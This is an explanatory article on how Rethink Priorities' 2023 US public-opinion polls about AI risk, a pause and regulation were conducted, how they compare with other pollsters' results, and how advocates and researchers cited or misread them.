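# How Rethink Priorities' 2023 polls on AI risk were used in policy debate

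## What did the two polls ask, and what did they find?

Jamie Elsey and David Moss ran two online surveys of US adults for Rethink Priorities, a think tank registered in California, one in April 2023 and one in June. The surveys asked how dangerous people thought artificial intelligence was and what they wanted done about it. They came shortly after two public appeals in which AI researchers and executives warned about the technology. People arguing over AI policy have since quoted the results, and have sometimes confused one question with another.

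Elsey, who did the statistical analysis for both polls, holds a doctorate in clinical psychology, according to Rethink Priorities' *Jamie Elsey* page. Moss, a researcher in moral psychology, is the think tank's Principal Research Director and oversees its survey work. Moss says the survey team mostly takes private commissions from organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from "longtermist" groups, which give great weight to the far future. Rethink Priorities paid for these two polls itself. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of that year's surveys by the research group AI Impacts, lists Rethink Priorities among several pollsters that "may have agendas". That is a fair reason to look closely at the wording and method, though several of the findings would be awkward for anyone campaigning about extinction risk.

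### The pause letter and the CAIS statement

The first appeal was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March ("the pause letter"). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Elon Musk, and by early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures.

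The CAIS statement, announced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), came out on 30 May. It says in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center wrote on the statement's page that it had kept the text short to make the most severe risks easier to talk about. The statement proposes no policy, so someone could consistently sign it and oppose a pause.

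### From an online panel to a national estimate

Elsey and Moss recruited their respondents on Prolific, a platform where people sign up for paid studies. This makes their respondents an opt-in panel rather than a random sample of the population. Before starting, respondents saw only the description "A survey about current attitudes", so an interest in AI was unlikely to draw them in. They earned £0.75 for about five minutes in April and £0.60 for about four minutes in June. Two attention checks screened out people who were not reading the questions. In April, 2,523 people took part and 2,444 remained for analysis; in June, 2,503 took part and 2,407 remained.

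Recruitment used no quotas, so the mix of ages, incomes and parties could differ from the country's. Elsey and Moss corrected for this afterwards with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which they describe in the appendix to their April report.

1. They fitted a statistical model of how answers vary with age, sex, race, education, household income, party and state. "Multilevel" means that where a group has few respondents, its estimate leans partly on the pattern in the rest of the sample.
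2. They took a table of how many US adults fall into each combination of these traits. Most of it came from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey, and they added party identification from a Harvard election study.
3. They predicted the answer for every combination and averaged the predictions, counting each one in proportion to its share of the population.

To take an invented example that considers only age, suppose a sample is 70% young and 30% old, and that 45% of the young and 60% of the old support some policy. Support in the sample is then 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 60 = 49.5%. If the population is 40% young and 60% old, the same answers give 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 60 = 54%, a majority instead of a narrow minority.

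The correction assumes that older people on Prolific have similar views to older people in general. If support among all older adults in the example were 50% and only the older panel members stood at 60%, the true figure would be 48%, and the reweighted one would be six points too high. Elsey and Moss partly tested this assumption by weighting the April answers a second way, taking account of how often people use the internet, and the results barely changed. Where infrequent users did differ, they tended to be more concerned about AI. Elsey and Moss could not survey people who are never online, about 7% of US adults in 2021, and they acknowledged that no weighting can remove every bias in who signs up. Every percentage below is the model's estimate for all US adults, not the raw share of people who gave that answer.

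### April: a pause, regulation and the end of humanity

Elsey and Moss adapted several of the April questions from recent polls by YouGov and Monmouth University, partly to see whether different wording would change the results. They report the poll in full in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023). The Effective Altruism Forum version dates the poll to 14 April in the summary but 21 April in the main text and methodology. The PDF gives 14 April throughout, including in the formal entry for data collection, so that date is very probably right.

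In the question about a pause, Elsey and Moss told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed an open letter, and briefly explained why others disagreed. An estimated 51% of adults would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Opposition was about one and a half times as common among men as among women. The oldest respondents were the most supportive, and support did not visibly differ by party. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every group examined.

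Support for regulation was higher still. When asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices, 70% said yes, 21% said no and 9% didn't know. Answers to this question did differ by party, with Democrats more in favour than Republicans or independents. A drug regulator can keep a product off the market, but a yes-or-no question doesn't show how many of the 70% wanted an agency to have that power over AI and how many simply liked the idea of official oversight.

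Only an estimated 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would wipe out humanity within 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". Yet 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, and only 15% ruled that out.

Elsey and Moss considered whether the fear of looking unhinged or naive had distorted people's answers about extinction. So they also asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely, since people may be franker about others' views than about their own. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, both above the 9% who gave that answer themselves. This could mean that some respondents held back, or equally that people are bad at guessing what others believe. Elsey and Moss said their data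 could not show which explanation was right.

When respondents had to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% picked nuclear war. Climate change came second, 8% picked a pandemic, and AI came last of the five named threats with 4%. When asked about AI's overall effect, 48% expected more good than harm, 31% expected more harm than good, and 19% expected equal amounts of each. Most respondents (72%) said that in their daily lives they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all.

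### June: the CAIS statement and the chance of extinction

The second poll ran on 2 and 3 June, within days of the CAIS statement's release. Elsey and Moss reported the results later that month in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023). They showed people the statement and asked, in varying order, whether they agreed with it and whether they supported it. An estimated 59% agreed and 26% disagreed, while 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to reject the statement, though a majority of them still backed it.

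Some of those who disagreed with the statement did not dispute that AI is dangerous. Moss and a colleague, Willem Sleegers, put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. According to Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), 36% of those who disagreed said that other priorities mattered more, often naming climate change, while 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Elsey and Moss also cautioned that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies to implement it, and that people may support such policies without ranking AI alongside nuclear war.

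In the second poll, Rethink Priorities replaced April's verbal scale with a percentage when it asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26% and the median was 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would say exactly zero.

These numbers differ widely because they summarize one lopsided set of answers in different ways. If ten invented respondents answered 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 27, 50, 60 and 90%, the most common answer would be 1%, the median (the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers) would be 15%, and the mean would be 26% (260 divided by 10). If the person who said 90% said 30% instead, the mean would drop to 20%, while the median and the most common answer would stay the same. In the June poll, a long tail of high answers raised the mean in the same way.

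It is arithmetically correct to say that Americans put the risk at 26%, but that figure describes hardly anyone's answer. A figure of 1% is also misleading, because half of respondents answered above 15%. Elsey and Moss advised anyone reporting such figures to show the full distribution. They also doubted that respondents always understand what their percentages imply, and expected answers to change with the question wording and response options.

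AI Impacts pointed to another survey in which the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 1%. It also argued that people must really put the chance far below 15%, since they see several other threats as bigger. The gap between the surveys is good evidence that the 15% figure is unreliable. The argument from other threats is weaker, because someone could consistently give AI 15% and nuclear war 30%.

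Worry hardly changed between April and June. In June, 68% worried at most a little, compared with the 72% first reported for April (the June write-up gives 71% for April, possibly because of rounding). A randomly chosen American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one chosen in April, where 50% would mean no difference.

### Four attitudes that are easy to confuse

Daily worry, extinction concern, perceived likelihood and choice of top threat are separate things, and Elsey and Moss measured only three of them.

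| Attitude | What people had to say | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daily worry | How much they worry in everyday life about AI's negative effects on themselves and society | 72% a little or not at all in April; 68% in June |
| Extinction concern | How concerned they are that AI could end the human race | Not asked in either poll; YouGov had asked it |
| Perceived likelihood | How probable extinction from AI is by a given date | April: at least moderately likely for 9% (10 years) and 22% (50 years). June: median 15% by 2100 |
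| Top threat | Which one danger is most likely to cause human extinction | April: AI 4%, nuclear war 42% |

Elsey and Moss deliberately did not ask how concerned people were about extinction. A person who says "very concerned" may mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that thinking about it makes them anxious. Elsey and Moss therefore asked about probability and anxiety separately. Their worry question, however, covers every negative effect of AI, including lost jobs, so it does not measure how many people fear extinction. In the April data, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were the most likely to worry, and that expectation was more closely tied to worry than belief in extinction was. Elsey and Moss also did not ask how much people worry about other issues, so the results don't show whether the 72% figure reflects unusual calm.

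The 4% figure is just as easy to over-read, because respondents could pick only one danger. If every American ranked AI just behind nuclear war, AI's share would be zero. In the discussion under the Forum version, a commenter replying on behalf of the survey team noted that many people might consider AI the second most likely cause, which the poll would not show.

One person can therefore give answers that seem contradictory but are consistent. Someone might put the chance of extinction from AI at 15%, name nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction, say they are very concerned about AI when a pollster asks, and still go a week without thinking about it.

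Elsey and Moss have kept asking about daily worry. Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, which uses data from early 2025, reports that worry was modestly higher than in 2023, but 37% still worried only a little and 19% not at all. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked a different question and found in June 2026 that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

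### How Elsey and Moss read the April results

In their April conclusions, Elsey and Moss expected the public to be "broadly receptive" to efforts to reduce the risks of AI, such as well-designed regulation and measures against an arms race between companies. They also thought there might be "little mass appeal" for positions more extreme than the public's level of concern, particularly as so many people expected AI to do good. They did not say which positions they meant, but a pause like the one they had asked about is very unlikely to be among them, since twice as many people supported it as opposed it.

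Rethink Priorities called the results preliminary and warned that some answers might be pseudo-opinions, made up on the spot because the questions were so unfamiliar. It expected events and media coverage to shift opinion further, and said it was describing public opinion without taking a view on what that opinion should be.

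## How did the results compare with other polls of the time?

Like Elsey and Moss, other pollsters in 2023 found that more Americans supported a pause than opposed it, and that many more were worried about extinction from AI than expected it soon. The exact percentages are much less dependable than this overall pattern. Pollsters who asked about roughly the same thing got figures 10 or 15 points apart, and almost 40 points apart on one question.

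Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) ran the first poll, telephoning a random sample of 805 adults in late January, before GPT-4 and the pause letter came out. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about a pause, and it followed up with a longer survey of 1,000 citizens from 7 to 11 April. In June, YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) covered both the pause and the CAIS statement, and its dates overlapped with those of the second poll by Rethink Priorities (2023). YouGov uses an opt-in panel, as Elsey and Moss did, but picks members who match a random sample from census data and then weights their answers.

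In July the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new advocacy group, hired YouGov to survey 1,001 voters. AIPI had a stake in the answers, since *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* describes the group's core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) used the largest random sample, 11,201 adults from a panel that Pew recruits by selecting home addresses at random.

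| Pollster | Dates (2023) | Sample | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April | 20,810 adults | Six-month pause, with the signatories' case | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| YouGov | 7–11 April | 1,000 citizens, split at random | Six-month pause: no arguments / signatories' case / both sides | 57% to 22% / 61% to 19% / 60% to 20% |
| Elsey and Moss | 14 April | 2,444 adults | Pause on certain kinds of AI research, both sides | 51% to 25% |
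| AIPI | 18–21 July | 1,001 voters | "Legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | 49% to 25% |
| YouGov | 7–11 April | 1,000 citizens | AI ending the human race, no date | 46% concerned; 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Elsey and Moss | 14 April | 2,444 adults | Extinction from AI within 10 or 50 years | 9% or 22% at least moderately likely |
| YouGov | 1–5 June | 2,000 citizens | CAIS statement | 55% agree, 18% disagree |
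| Rethink Priorities | 2–3 June | 2,407 adults | CAIS statement | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
| Monmouth | 26–30 January | 805 adults, by phone | FDA-style agency for AI | 55% favour, 41% oppose |
| Elsey and Moss | 14 April | 2,444 adults | FDA-style agency for AI | 70% yes, 21% no |
| Monmouth | 26–30 January | 805 adults, by phone | AI's effect on society | 9% more good, 41% more harm |
| Elsey and Moss | 14 April | 2,444 adults | AI's overall effect | 48% more good, 31% more harm |
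| Pew | 31 July–6 August | 11,201 adults | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% more concerned, 10% more excited |

### Did neutral wording lower support for a pause?

In its first question, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", and gave no argument against a pause. Of those asked, 41% strongly supported a pause and 28% somewhat supported one. After criticism online and in the media, YouGov tested the wording in its second survey by randomly giving each person one of three versions. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with only the technology leaders' argument and 60% with arguments from both sides.

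YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it had tried. But with only roughly 330 people per version, each percentage has a margin of error of about five points, so YouGov could easily have missed a modest effect. The same text also got 69% on 3 April and 61% in the follow-up a week later. In the follow-up, YouGov asked about the pause after its questions on extinction and limited the sample to citizens. Either change could have contributed to the difference, as could the passage of time.

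Elsey and Moss suggested that their lower figure, 51%, might come from "somewhat more neutral framing". They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where YouGov had written "more than 1,000". They hoped to reduce demand effects, respondents' tendency to give the answer they think the questioner wants. They also attributed the opposing view to "other technology leaders", while YouGov's two-sided version attributed it to unnamed critics.

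YouGov's experiment gives little support to this explanation. Adding the critics' case lowered support by one point, to 60%, which is still nine points above Elsey and Moss's figure. The experiment did not test changing "more than 1,000" to "some", or presenting the dispute as between technology leaders. Those details may have mattered more than simply including a counterargument.

The answer scale is another possible cause. Elsey and Moss offered a neutral option, which 20% chose, and some of those people might have backed a pause if they had been pushed. To set the undecided aside, we can divide the number of supporters by the number who took either side:

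- Elsey and Moss: 51 / (51 + 25) = 67%
- YouGov, both sides presented: 60 / (60 + 20) = 75%
- AIPI, legally enforced pause: 49 / (49 + 25) = 66%

The gap between Elsey and Moss and YouGov only shrinks from nine points to eight. That is weak evidence against the scale as the main cause, because the calculation assumes that people in the middle would split like everyone else. If most of the neutral group leaned towards a pause, the scale could still account for the missing support. It would not account for the extra opposition, 25% against YouGov's 20%, since a neutral option gives nobody a new reason to oppose a pause. (Five points is close to what chance could produce in a group of 330.)

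The June polls allow a better test, because both asked people about the exact text of the CAIS statement in the same week. Among those who took a side, 69% agreed in the Rethink Priorities poll and 75% in YouGov's. Rethink Priorities again found a less favourable balance, and this time the wording of the statement can't explain the difference. Its respondents on Prolific may have been a little less receptive to warnings about AI than YouGov's panel, even after weighting. The two polls also had different answer options, so this isn't certain, but the comparison suggests that neutral framing explains at most a small part of Rethink Priorities' less favourable results.

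AIPI's 66% is almost identical to Elsey and Moss's 67%, but this may be a coincidence, because AIPI asked voters three months later about a legally mandated pause. Elsey and Moss had wondered whether their pause drew similar support across parties because people imagined developers stopping voluntarily. AIPI's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes* reports that Republicans favoured even a mandatory pause by two to one, so the prospect of government enforcement does not seem to have put them off.

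Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least about two to one in every version, including YouGov's June question, which presented no arguments (56% to 20%). People were much less supportive of anything permanent. In a March survey by the consultancy Public First, listed in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), 24% said banning new AI research was a good idea and 48% said it was a bad one.

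### How many people wanted AI to slow down?

AIPI announced that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, but those two numbers seem to come from different questions. In the list by AI Impacts, 72% said "we should slow down the development and deployment" of AI and 12% wanted it to go faster. On a separate question, asked after brief arguments, 82% favored going "slowly and deliberately" and 8% favored speeding up. The correct comparison is therefore 72% to 12%, which is still a large majority for slowing down.

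Surveys that let people endorse the current pace found less demand for a slowdown. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow. A Public First poll taken just before the pause letter found that 33% favoured slowing down, 39% favoured keeping roughly the same pace and 11% favoured accelerating.

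The polls' more dependable result is that few Americans, between 2.5% and 12%, wanted faster development. It would be a stretch to say that seven in ten wanted a slowdown, since many of them might have chosen the current pace if a pollster had offered that option.

### Concern about extinction, and belief in it

YouGov's first April survey asked people how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". According to YouGov (2023), 46% were concerned, 19% very and 27% somewhat. The question came straight after the one about the pause, which mentioned profound risks, so YouGov changed the order in the second survey. It first asked about human extinction in general, then about AI and eight other possible causes. It also let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, and 10% did. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was again 46%.

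That shows the figure is stable, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity that led Elsey and Moss to avoid asking about concern: an answer may reflect how probable extinction seems or how bad it would be. One person might put the chance of extinction at 1% and be very concerned because everyone would die, while another might put it at 30% but not be concerned at all because they expect it in a thousand years. A poll about concern would count only the first person, even though the second would give the higher answer in a poll about probability.

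YouGov's own results show that people can think a threat is likely without being concerned about it. In its poll, 62% of people thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the shares were close, with 44% thinking it likely and 46% concerned, so it is easy to assume that the two questions measure the same thing.

Naming a particular cause may also raise concern. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without giving a cause, 43% were at least somewhat concerned, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov described this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a specific event above a more general one that includes it.

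In YouGov's survey, 44% thought extinction from AI at least somewhat likely, compared with Elsey and Moss's 9% for the next 10 years and 22% for the next 50. Most of the difference probably comes from the time frames, because YouGov set no deadline for AI and people could have had any century in mind. In the same survey, 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, but only 18% thought so for the next decade. That 18% covered every cause, including nuclear war, so 9% for AI alone is unsurprising. The scales also differed, and people may choose "somewhat likely" more readily than "moderately likely".

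AIPI reported that 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event (83% in the subheading of the same release). The 86% combines 28% who thought this extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely. Without the last group, the total is 53%. The question set no date. AIPI also reported that 76% "believe" AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, but according to the list by AI Impacts, 76% were extremely, very or somewhat *concerned* about such a threat. AIPI had reported concern as belief, the confusion that Elsey and Moss were trying to avoid.

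Even the pattern by age is unclear. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Monmouth asked how worried people were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and found 55% worried overall. In its poll, older people were more worried, with 61% of those 55 and over compared with 46% of those under 35. This may be partly because YouGov used an online panel and Monmouth polled by telephone.

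Concern did not keep rising as AI improved. When YouGov (2023) repeated its question in November, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned. By late 2024, YouGov's figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*.

### Support for a regulator

Monmouth asked about a federal agency for AI modelled on the FDA, as did Elsey and Moss. Monmouth found 55% in favour and 41% against, while Elsey and Moss found 70% in favour and 21% against.

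The results may differ partly because some polls made it easier to avoid taking a side. Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when someone volunteered it, and 4% did. In AIPI's poll, 56% supported a federal agency, 14% opposed one and 30% were unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. Support was almost the same as in Monmouth's poll, but opposition was about a third as large, so many of the people who told Monmouth they opposed an agency may have had no firm view.

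This does not explain why support was 15 points higher in Elsey and Moss's poll than in Monmouth's. Only 9% of Elsey and Moss's respondents said they didn't know, and among people who took a side the gap is even wider, 77% to 57%. In September, a poll by VPA, a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, found 62% in favour of a federal agency and 38% opposed, which is closer to Monmouth's result (VPA 2023). If support did rise between January and April, when GPT-4 and the pause letter were in the news, it would have had to fall again by the autumn.

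The wording of the questions is a more plausible explanation for the difference. Elsey and Moss asked whether AI *should be regulated* by a federal agency, yes or no, with the FDA comparison in brackets. Monmouth asked whether people would favour or oppose *having* such an agency. Someone who wants rules for AI but dislikes new bureaucracies could say yes to the first question and oppose the agency in the second. The FDA comparison may also put off some Republicans, since 36% of them supported Monmouth's agency, while 54% supported VPA's, which wasn't compared to the FDA.

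In Monmouth's poll, 76% of adults under 35 were in favour, compared with just under half of older adults. Elsey and Moss weighted for age, but if older people on Prolific think more like young people than older people in general do, that would also have raised their figure.

### More good than harm?

Elsey and Moss said their results differed most from earlier polls on the effects of AI on society, and they were not sure why. Monmouth found that 9% expected more good than harm, 41% more harm than good and 46% equal amounts. Elsey and Moss found 48%, 31% and 19%, respectively.

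Monmouth offered only three answers, so people who leaned slightly towards good or harm may have chosen "about equal" because the alternatives sounded too firm. Elsey and Moss offered more gradations, which let such people express a mild preference. That may well account for the smaller middle group, but it can't explain the whole difference between the polls. The middle group was 27 points smaller, and even if all of those people had moved to the optimistic side, Monmouth's 9% would have risen only to 36%. The share expecting more harm was also 10 points lower, which a finer scale alone would not cause.

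The two polls also described AI differently. Monmouth told its respondents that people sometimes refer to AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", then asked what would happen if scientists "really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence", as though AI did not yet exist. Elsey and Moss thought this description might encourage people to imagine something hostile or frightening. If so, those respondents were answering a different question from people who pictured ChatGPT or a better search engine.

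A real change in opinion between January and April is much less likely. When Monmouth asked the same question in 2015, 11% were optimistic, so the share had barely changed in eight years. Pew also found that Americans grew warier of AI during 2023.

Elsey and Moss's 48% is also high compared with YouGov's June survey, which asked about AI's effects on society without mentioning machines that think. In that survey, 29% called the effects positive, 35% negative and 25% neither. One remaining possibility is that people on Prolific like technology more than the general public does. That would fit with their slightly greater opposition to the pause and the CAIS statement, and would mean that Elsey and Moss's poll somewhat understated unease about AI. This is a guess, because nobody asked both panels the same questions with the same answer options.

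### What Pew asked

Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 38% in December 2022. Another 10% were more excited than concerned, and 36% felt both equally. Because Pew recruits respondents at random and kept the wording the same, the 14-point rise in concern is better evidence of a change in public opinion than any comparison between different pollsters' results.

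Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) lists the questions Pew asked for the release: how much people had heard about AI, whether they felt concerned or excited, and whether AI was doing more to help or hurt in eight areas of life. No question mentioned stopping AI research or the end of humanity, so the results are not evidence of what people thought about a pause or extinction. Someone could be more concerned than excited purely because of privacy, where 53% thought AI did more harm and 10% more good. In five of the eight areas, including medical care and car safety, more people thought AI helped than thought it hurt.

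## Who cited the polls, and for what?

People who cited Elsey and Moss's polls mostly used three results: 51% support for a pause, 70% support for a federal regulator and 59% agreement with the CAIS statement. Those outside Rethink Priorities tended to leave out that few Americans worried about AI from day to day, and that AI came last when respondents chose the most likely cause of extinction. The known citations are few, and nearly all come from campaigners and researchers who already worked on AI.

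### Rethink Priorities' press release

Elsey and Moss dated their report on the April poll 22 May 2023. Rethink Priorities did not issue a press release until 28 September, when it announced the April and June polls together with the follow-up study of people who disagreed with the CAIS statement. According to the headline, which did not mention a pause or extinction, most Americans supported AI regulation, "believing that AI risk mitigation is a global priority".

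The polls can't show that people wanted regulation because they saw AI risk as a global priority, as the word "believing" in the headline suggests. The two halves of the headline come from different samples, polled seven weeks apart. Elsey and Moss asked about a regulator in April, before the CAIS statement existed. The statement is also only about extinction, while "AI risk" could include other harms, such as biased hiring software.

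Below the headline, Rethink Priorities was much more forthcoming. It reported that 68% of respondents worried about AI a little or not at all in their daily lives, that only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, and that more people expected good from AI than harm. The 68% came from June, and Rethink Priorities omitted April's 72%, which would have supported the same point slightly more strongly. For the chance of extinction, it listed the most common answer, the median and the mean together, so readers of the list would see more than the 26%.

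The release also reported why some people disagreed with the CAIS statement. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of younger respondents said other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% of older ones. Of everyone who disagreed, 7.9% thought AI was not yet a threat but might become one.

Rethink Priorities left out one finding that a campaigner would have liked, that 67% thought AI at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people. It also left out most of the warnings in the full reports. It described the samples as "post-stratified to be representative of the U.S. population" but did not mention that respondents came from an opt-in panel or warn about pseudo-opinions. The most serious omission is Elsey and Moss's caution that people who agree with the CAIS statement may not support particular policies, because the headline could lead readers to connect the two.

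### Elmore's case for campaigning in public

Holly Elmore, an American advocate of a pause, cited the 51% in a 2023 essay for the effective altruism community. She argued that people worried about AI had relied too heavily on an "inside game" of technical research and quiet work within companies and governments, and should add an "outside game" of protests, open letters and other public pressure. She favoured demanding a global, indefinite moratorium on the most advanced models until it was safe to continue.

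Elmore cited polls because she expected politicians to see a pause as a safer position once they knew that voters liked it. She called the public "shockingly supportive" and first cited YouGov's figure of 58–61% support, adding in brackets that Rethink Priorities had replicated the poll and got 51%. She then cited a late-August poll in which 58% supported a six-month pause.

Elmore could have cited a higher number, since YouGov's first poll had found 69%, but she used the same range for YouGov that Elsey and Moss gave in their own summary. The word "replicated" needs some qualification, because Rethink Priorities had set out to "conceptually replicate and extend" YouGov's poll, which means asking about the same subject in a somewhat different way. Its result supports the claim that more people backed a pause than opposed one, but its lower figure is a reason to doubt that about 60% backed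 it.

The bigger problem is that neither poll asked about Elmore's proposal, a worldwide halt with no end date. YouGov asked about a six-month pause, and Elsey and Moss asked about a pause on certain kinds of research. Someone could easily support a limited pause and oppose an indefinite worldwide halt, perhaps because they expect AI to do more good than harm, as 48% of Elsey and Moss's respondents did. Elmore mentioned neither that 48% nor the 25% who opposed a pause.

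She also left out the April poll's finding that support for a pause did not visibly differ by party, which would have helped her. Her greatest fear about campaigning was that a pause would become a partisan cause. She imagined Donald Trump adopting the slogan and his opponents turning against it overnight. The poll showed little sign that the issue had become partisan yet.

The 70% support for a regulator was less useful to Elmore, who thought "Regulate AI" was a confusing message because people can regulate AI in many conflicting ways. She thought "Pause AI" was short and hard to misunderstand.

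### Clare's case for regulation, and a reply from the pollsters

In October 2023, Stephen Clare argued for the opposite choice of message, comparing the pause campaign with NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), people who oppose new building near their homes. He wrote that successful opponents of housebuilding in England ask for homes that are affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife, and rarely demand that building stop. If developers can't meet those conditions, he wrote, the homes don't get built.

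Clare suggested that people worried about AI do the same. They could ask governments to make companies prove that a model is safe before releasing it, and to require independent audits, ethics reviews and compensation for workers whose jobs AI automates. Clare thought this would be easier to win support for than a pause, and closer to what most people worried about AI safety want, which is safe progress rather than an end to it.

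Clare gave no polling evidence, but a commenter supplied some. The commenter called the April poll "our results", so was presumably on the survey team. They agreed that regulation might be easier to advocate, but thought the difference was "perhaps not so big as one might imagine". They expected the difference to depend on the details of each policy and how campaigners presented it. They quoted both results in full, including the percentages opposed and undecided, which few other users of the polls did.

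Support for regulation was 19 points higher than support for a pause, 70% to 51%. Much of that gap may come from the answer options, because Elsey and Moss offered a neutral answer on the pause but only yes, no or don't know on regulation. Among people who took a side, the gap falls to 10 points, 77% to 67%. Opposition differed by four points, with 25% against the pause and 21% against regulation. The commenter was therefore right that the difference is modest, at least if people who chose the neutral answer would have split like those who took a side.

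But this doesn't refute Clare. Elsey and Moss asked about each policy separately, so respondents didn't have to choose between them. Whether a demand is good politics also depends on how hard companies fight it and how many lawmakers will vote for it, which a survey of the public can't measure.

It is also unclear how different the two demands are. Another commenter pointed out that if nobody yet knows how to prove an advanced model safe, requiring proof amounts to a pause. Clare accepted that the requirements might be hard to meet, and thought they should be. The 70% who supported an agency never specified how strict it should be, so they may not support rules that would stop development.

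Other readers disputed Clare's political analogy. One replied that campaigners against genetically modified crops and nuclear power had openly opposed the technology itself. Another argued that extreme demands can make moderate ones respectable, citing Extinction Rebellion, whose call for Britain to reach net-zero emissions by 2025 may have helped bring the 2050 target into the mainstream. If that is right, a demand can be useful even when it polls worse than the alternative, and the gap between 51% and 70% matters less.

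### PauseAI's list of polls

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, keeps an online list called *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*. In October 2024, it included two results from Rethink Priorities. PauseAI listed 50% support for the pause and 25% opposition. The published estimate of support was 51%, so the mistake makes the result look slightly less favorable to PauseAI's cause, though neither figure is precise enough to establish a majority.

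PauseAI reported the poll results on the CAIS statement in unusual detail, which is fairer than quoting the 59% alone. It listed the shares who agreed, disagreed, supported and opposed, as well as the neutral shares, which were 12% for the agreement question and 18% for the support question.

Under the title, PauseAI asked how much ordinary people and experts worry about AI risks. Elsey and Moss had twice asked the public almost exactly that, and found that around seven in ten worried a little or not at all. PauseAI left out this result but included a British poll by Public First in which about half of respondents were very or somewhat worried that AI would cause human extinction. The two results are compatible, but a reader who saw only the second would probably overestimate how much people think about AI.

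By January 2026, PauseAI listed only one Rethink Priorities result, the one on the CAIS statement. It had removed the finding that 50% supported a pause, as well as an alarming survey of AI engineers, and gave no reason for either change. It still listed other polls on the subject, including one by the Sentience Institute in which 69.1% supported a six-month pause. It also repeated AIPI's mismatched comparison of 72% for slowing AI down with 8% for speeding it up.

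### How researchers used the polls

In its September 2023 digest, AI Impacts listed the 51% and 25% figures with four other results on a pause. It also noted that respondents had read arguments from both sides. It concluded from these and similar polls that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. This claim is narrower than Elmore's and fits the poll questions better.

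AI Impacts also noted a result that campaigners had ignored: 10% of Rethink Priorities' respondents thought AI was already more intelligent than people. The figure was 6% in a YouGov poll and 22% in another poll. AI Impacts took this as a hint that surveys about AI may attract many absurd or careless answers. If so, small percentages are especially suspect, including the 9% who thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. But some of the 10% may have been thinking of tasks like chess or arithmetic, where AI can reasonably be called more intelligent.

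The most substantial academic use was in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys from North America and Europe for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In its discussion of regulation, the review cites Elsey and Moss's finding of 70% support for an FDA-style agency, along with Monmouth's 55%, as evidence of broad support for governing AI, but does not cite the 51% support for a pause.

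Dreksler and colleagues reported support for a federal agency at 55% in January 2023, 70% in April and 56% in July. They dated each poll but did not explain why the figures differed, so a reader could wrongly conclude that support rose sharply in the spring and fell back by summer.

They also called Elsey and Moss's question about daily worry a "useful approach" to measuring everyday anxiety about AI. They didn't report the answer in that discussion, even though they went on to complain that too few studies examine how much concern about AI affects people day to day. They separately concluded that AI ranked low among global risks, but based this on other surveys, not on Elsey and Moss's 4%.

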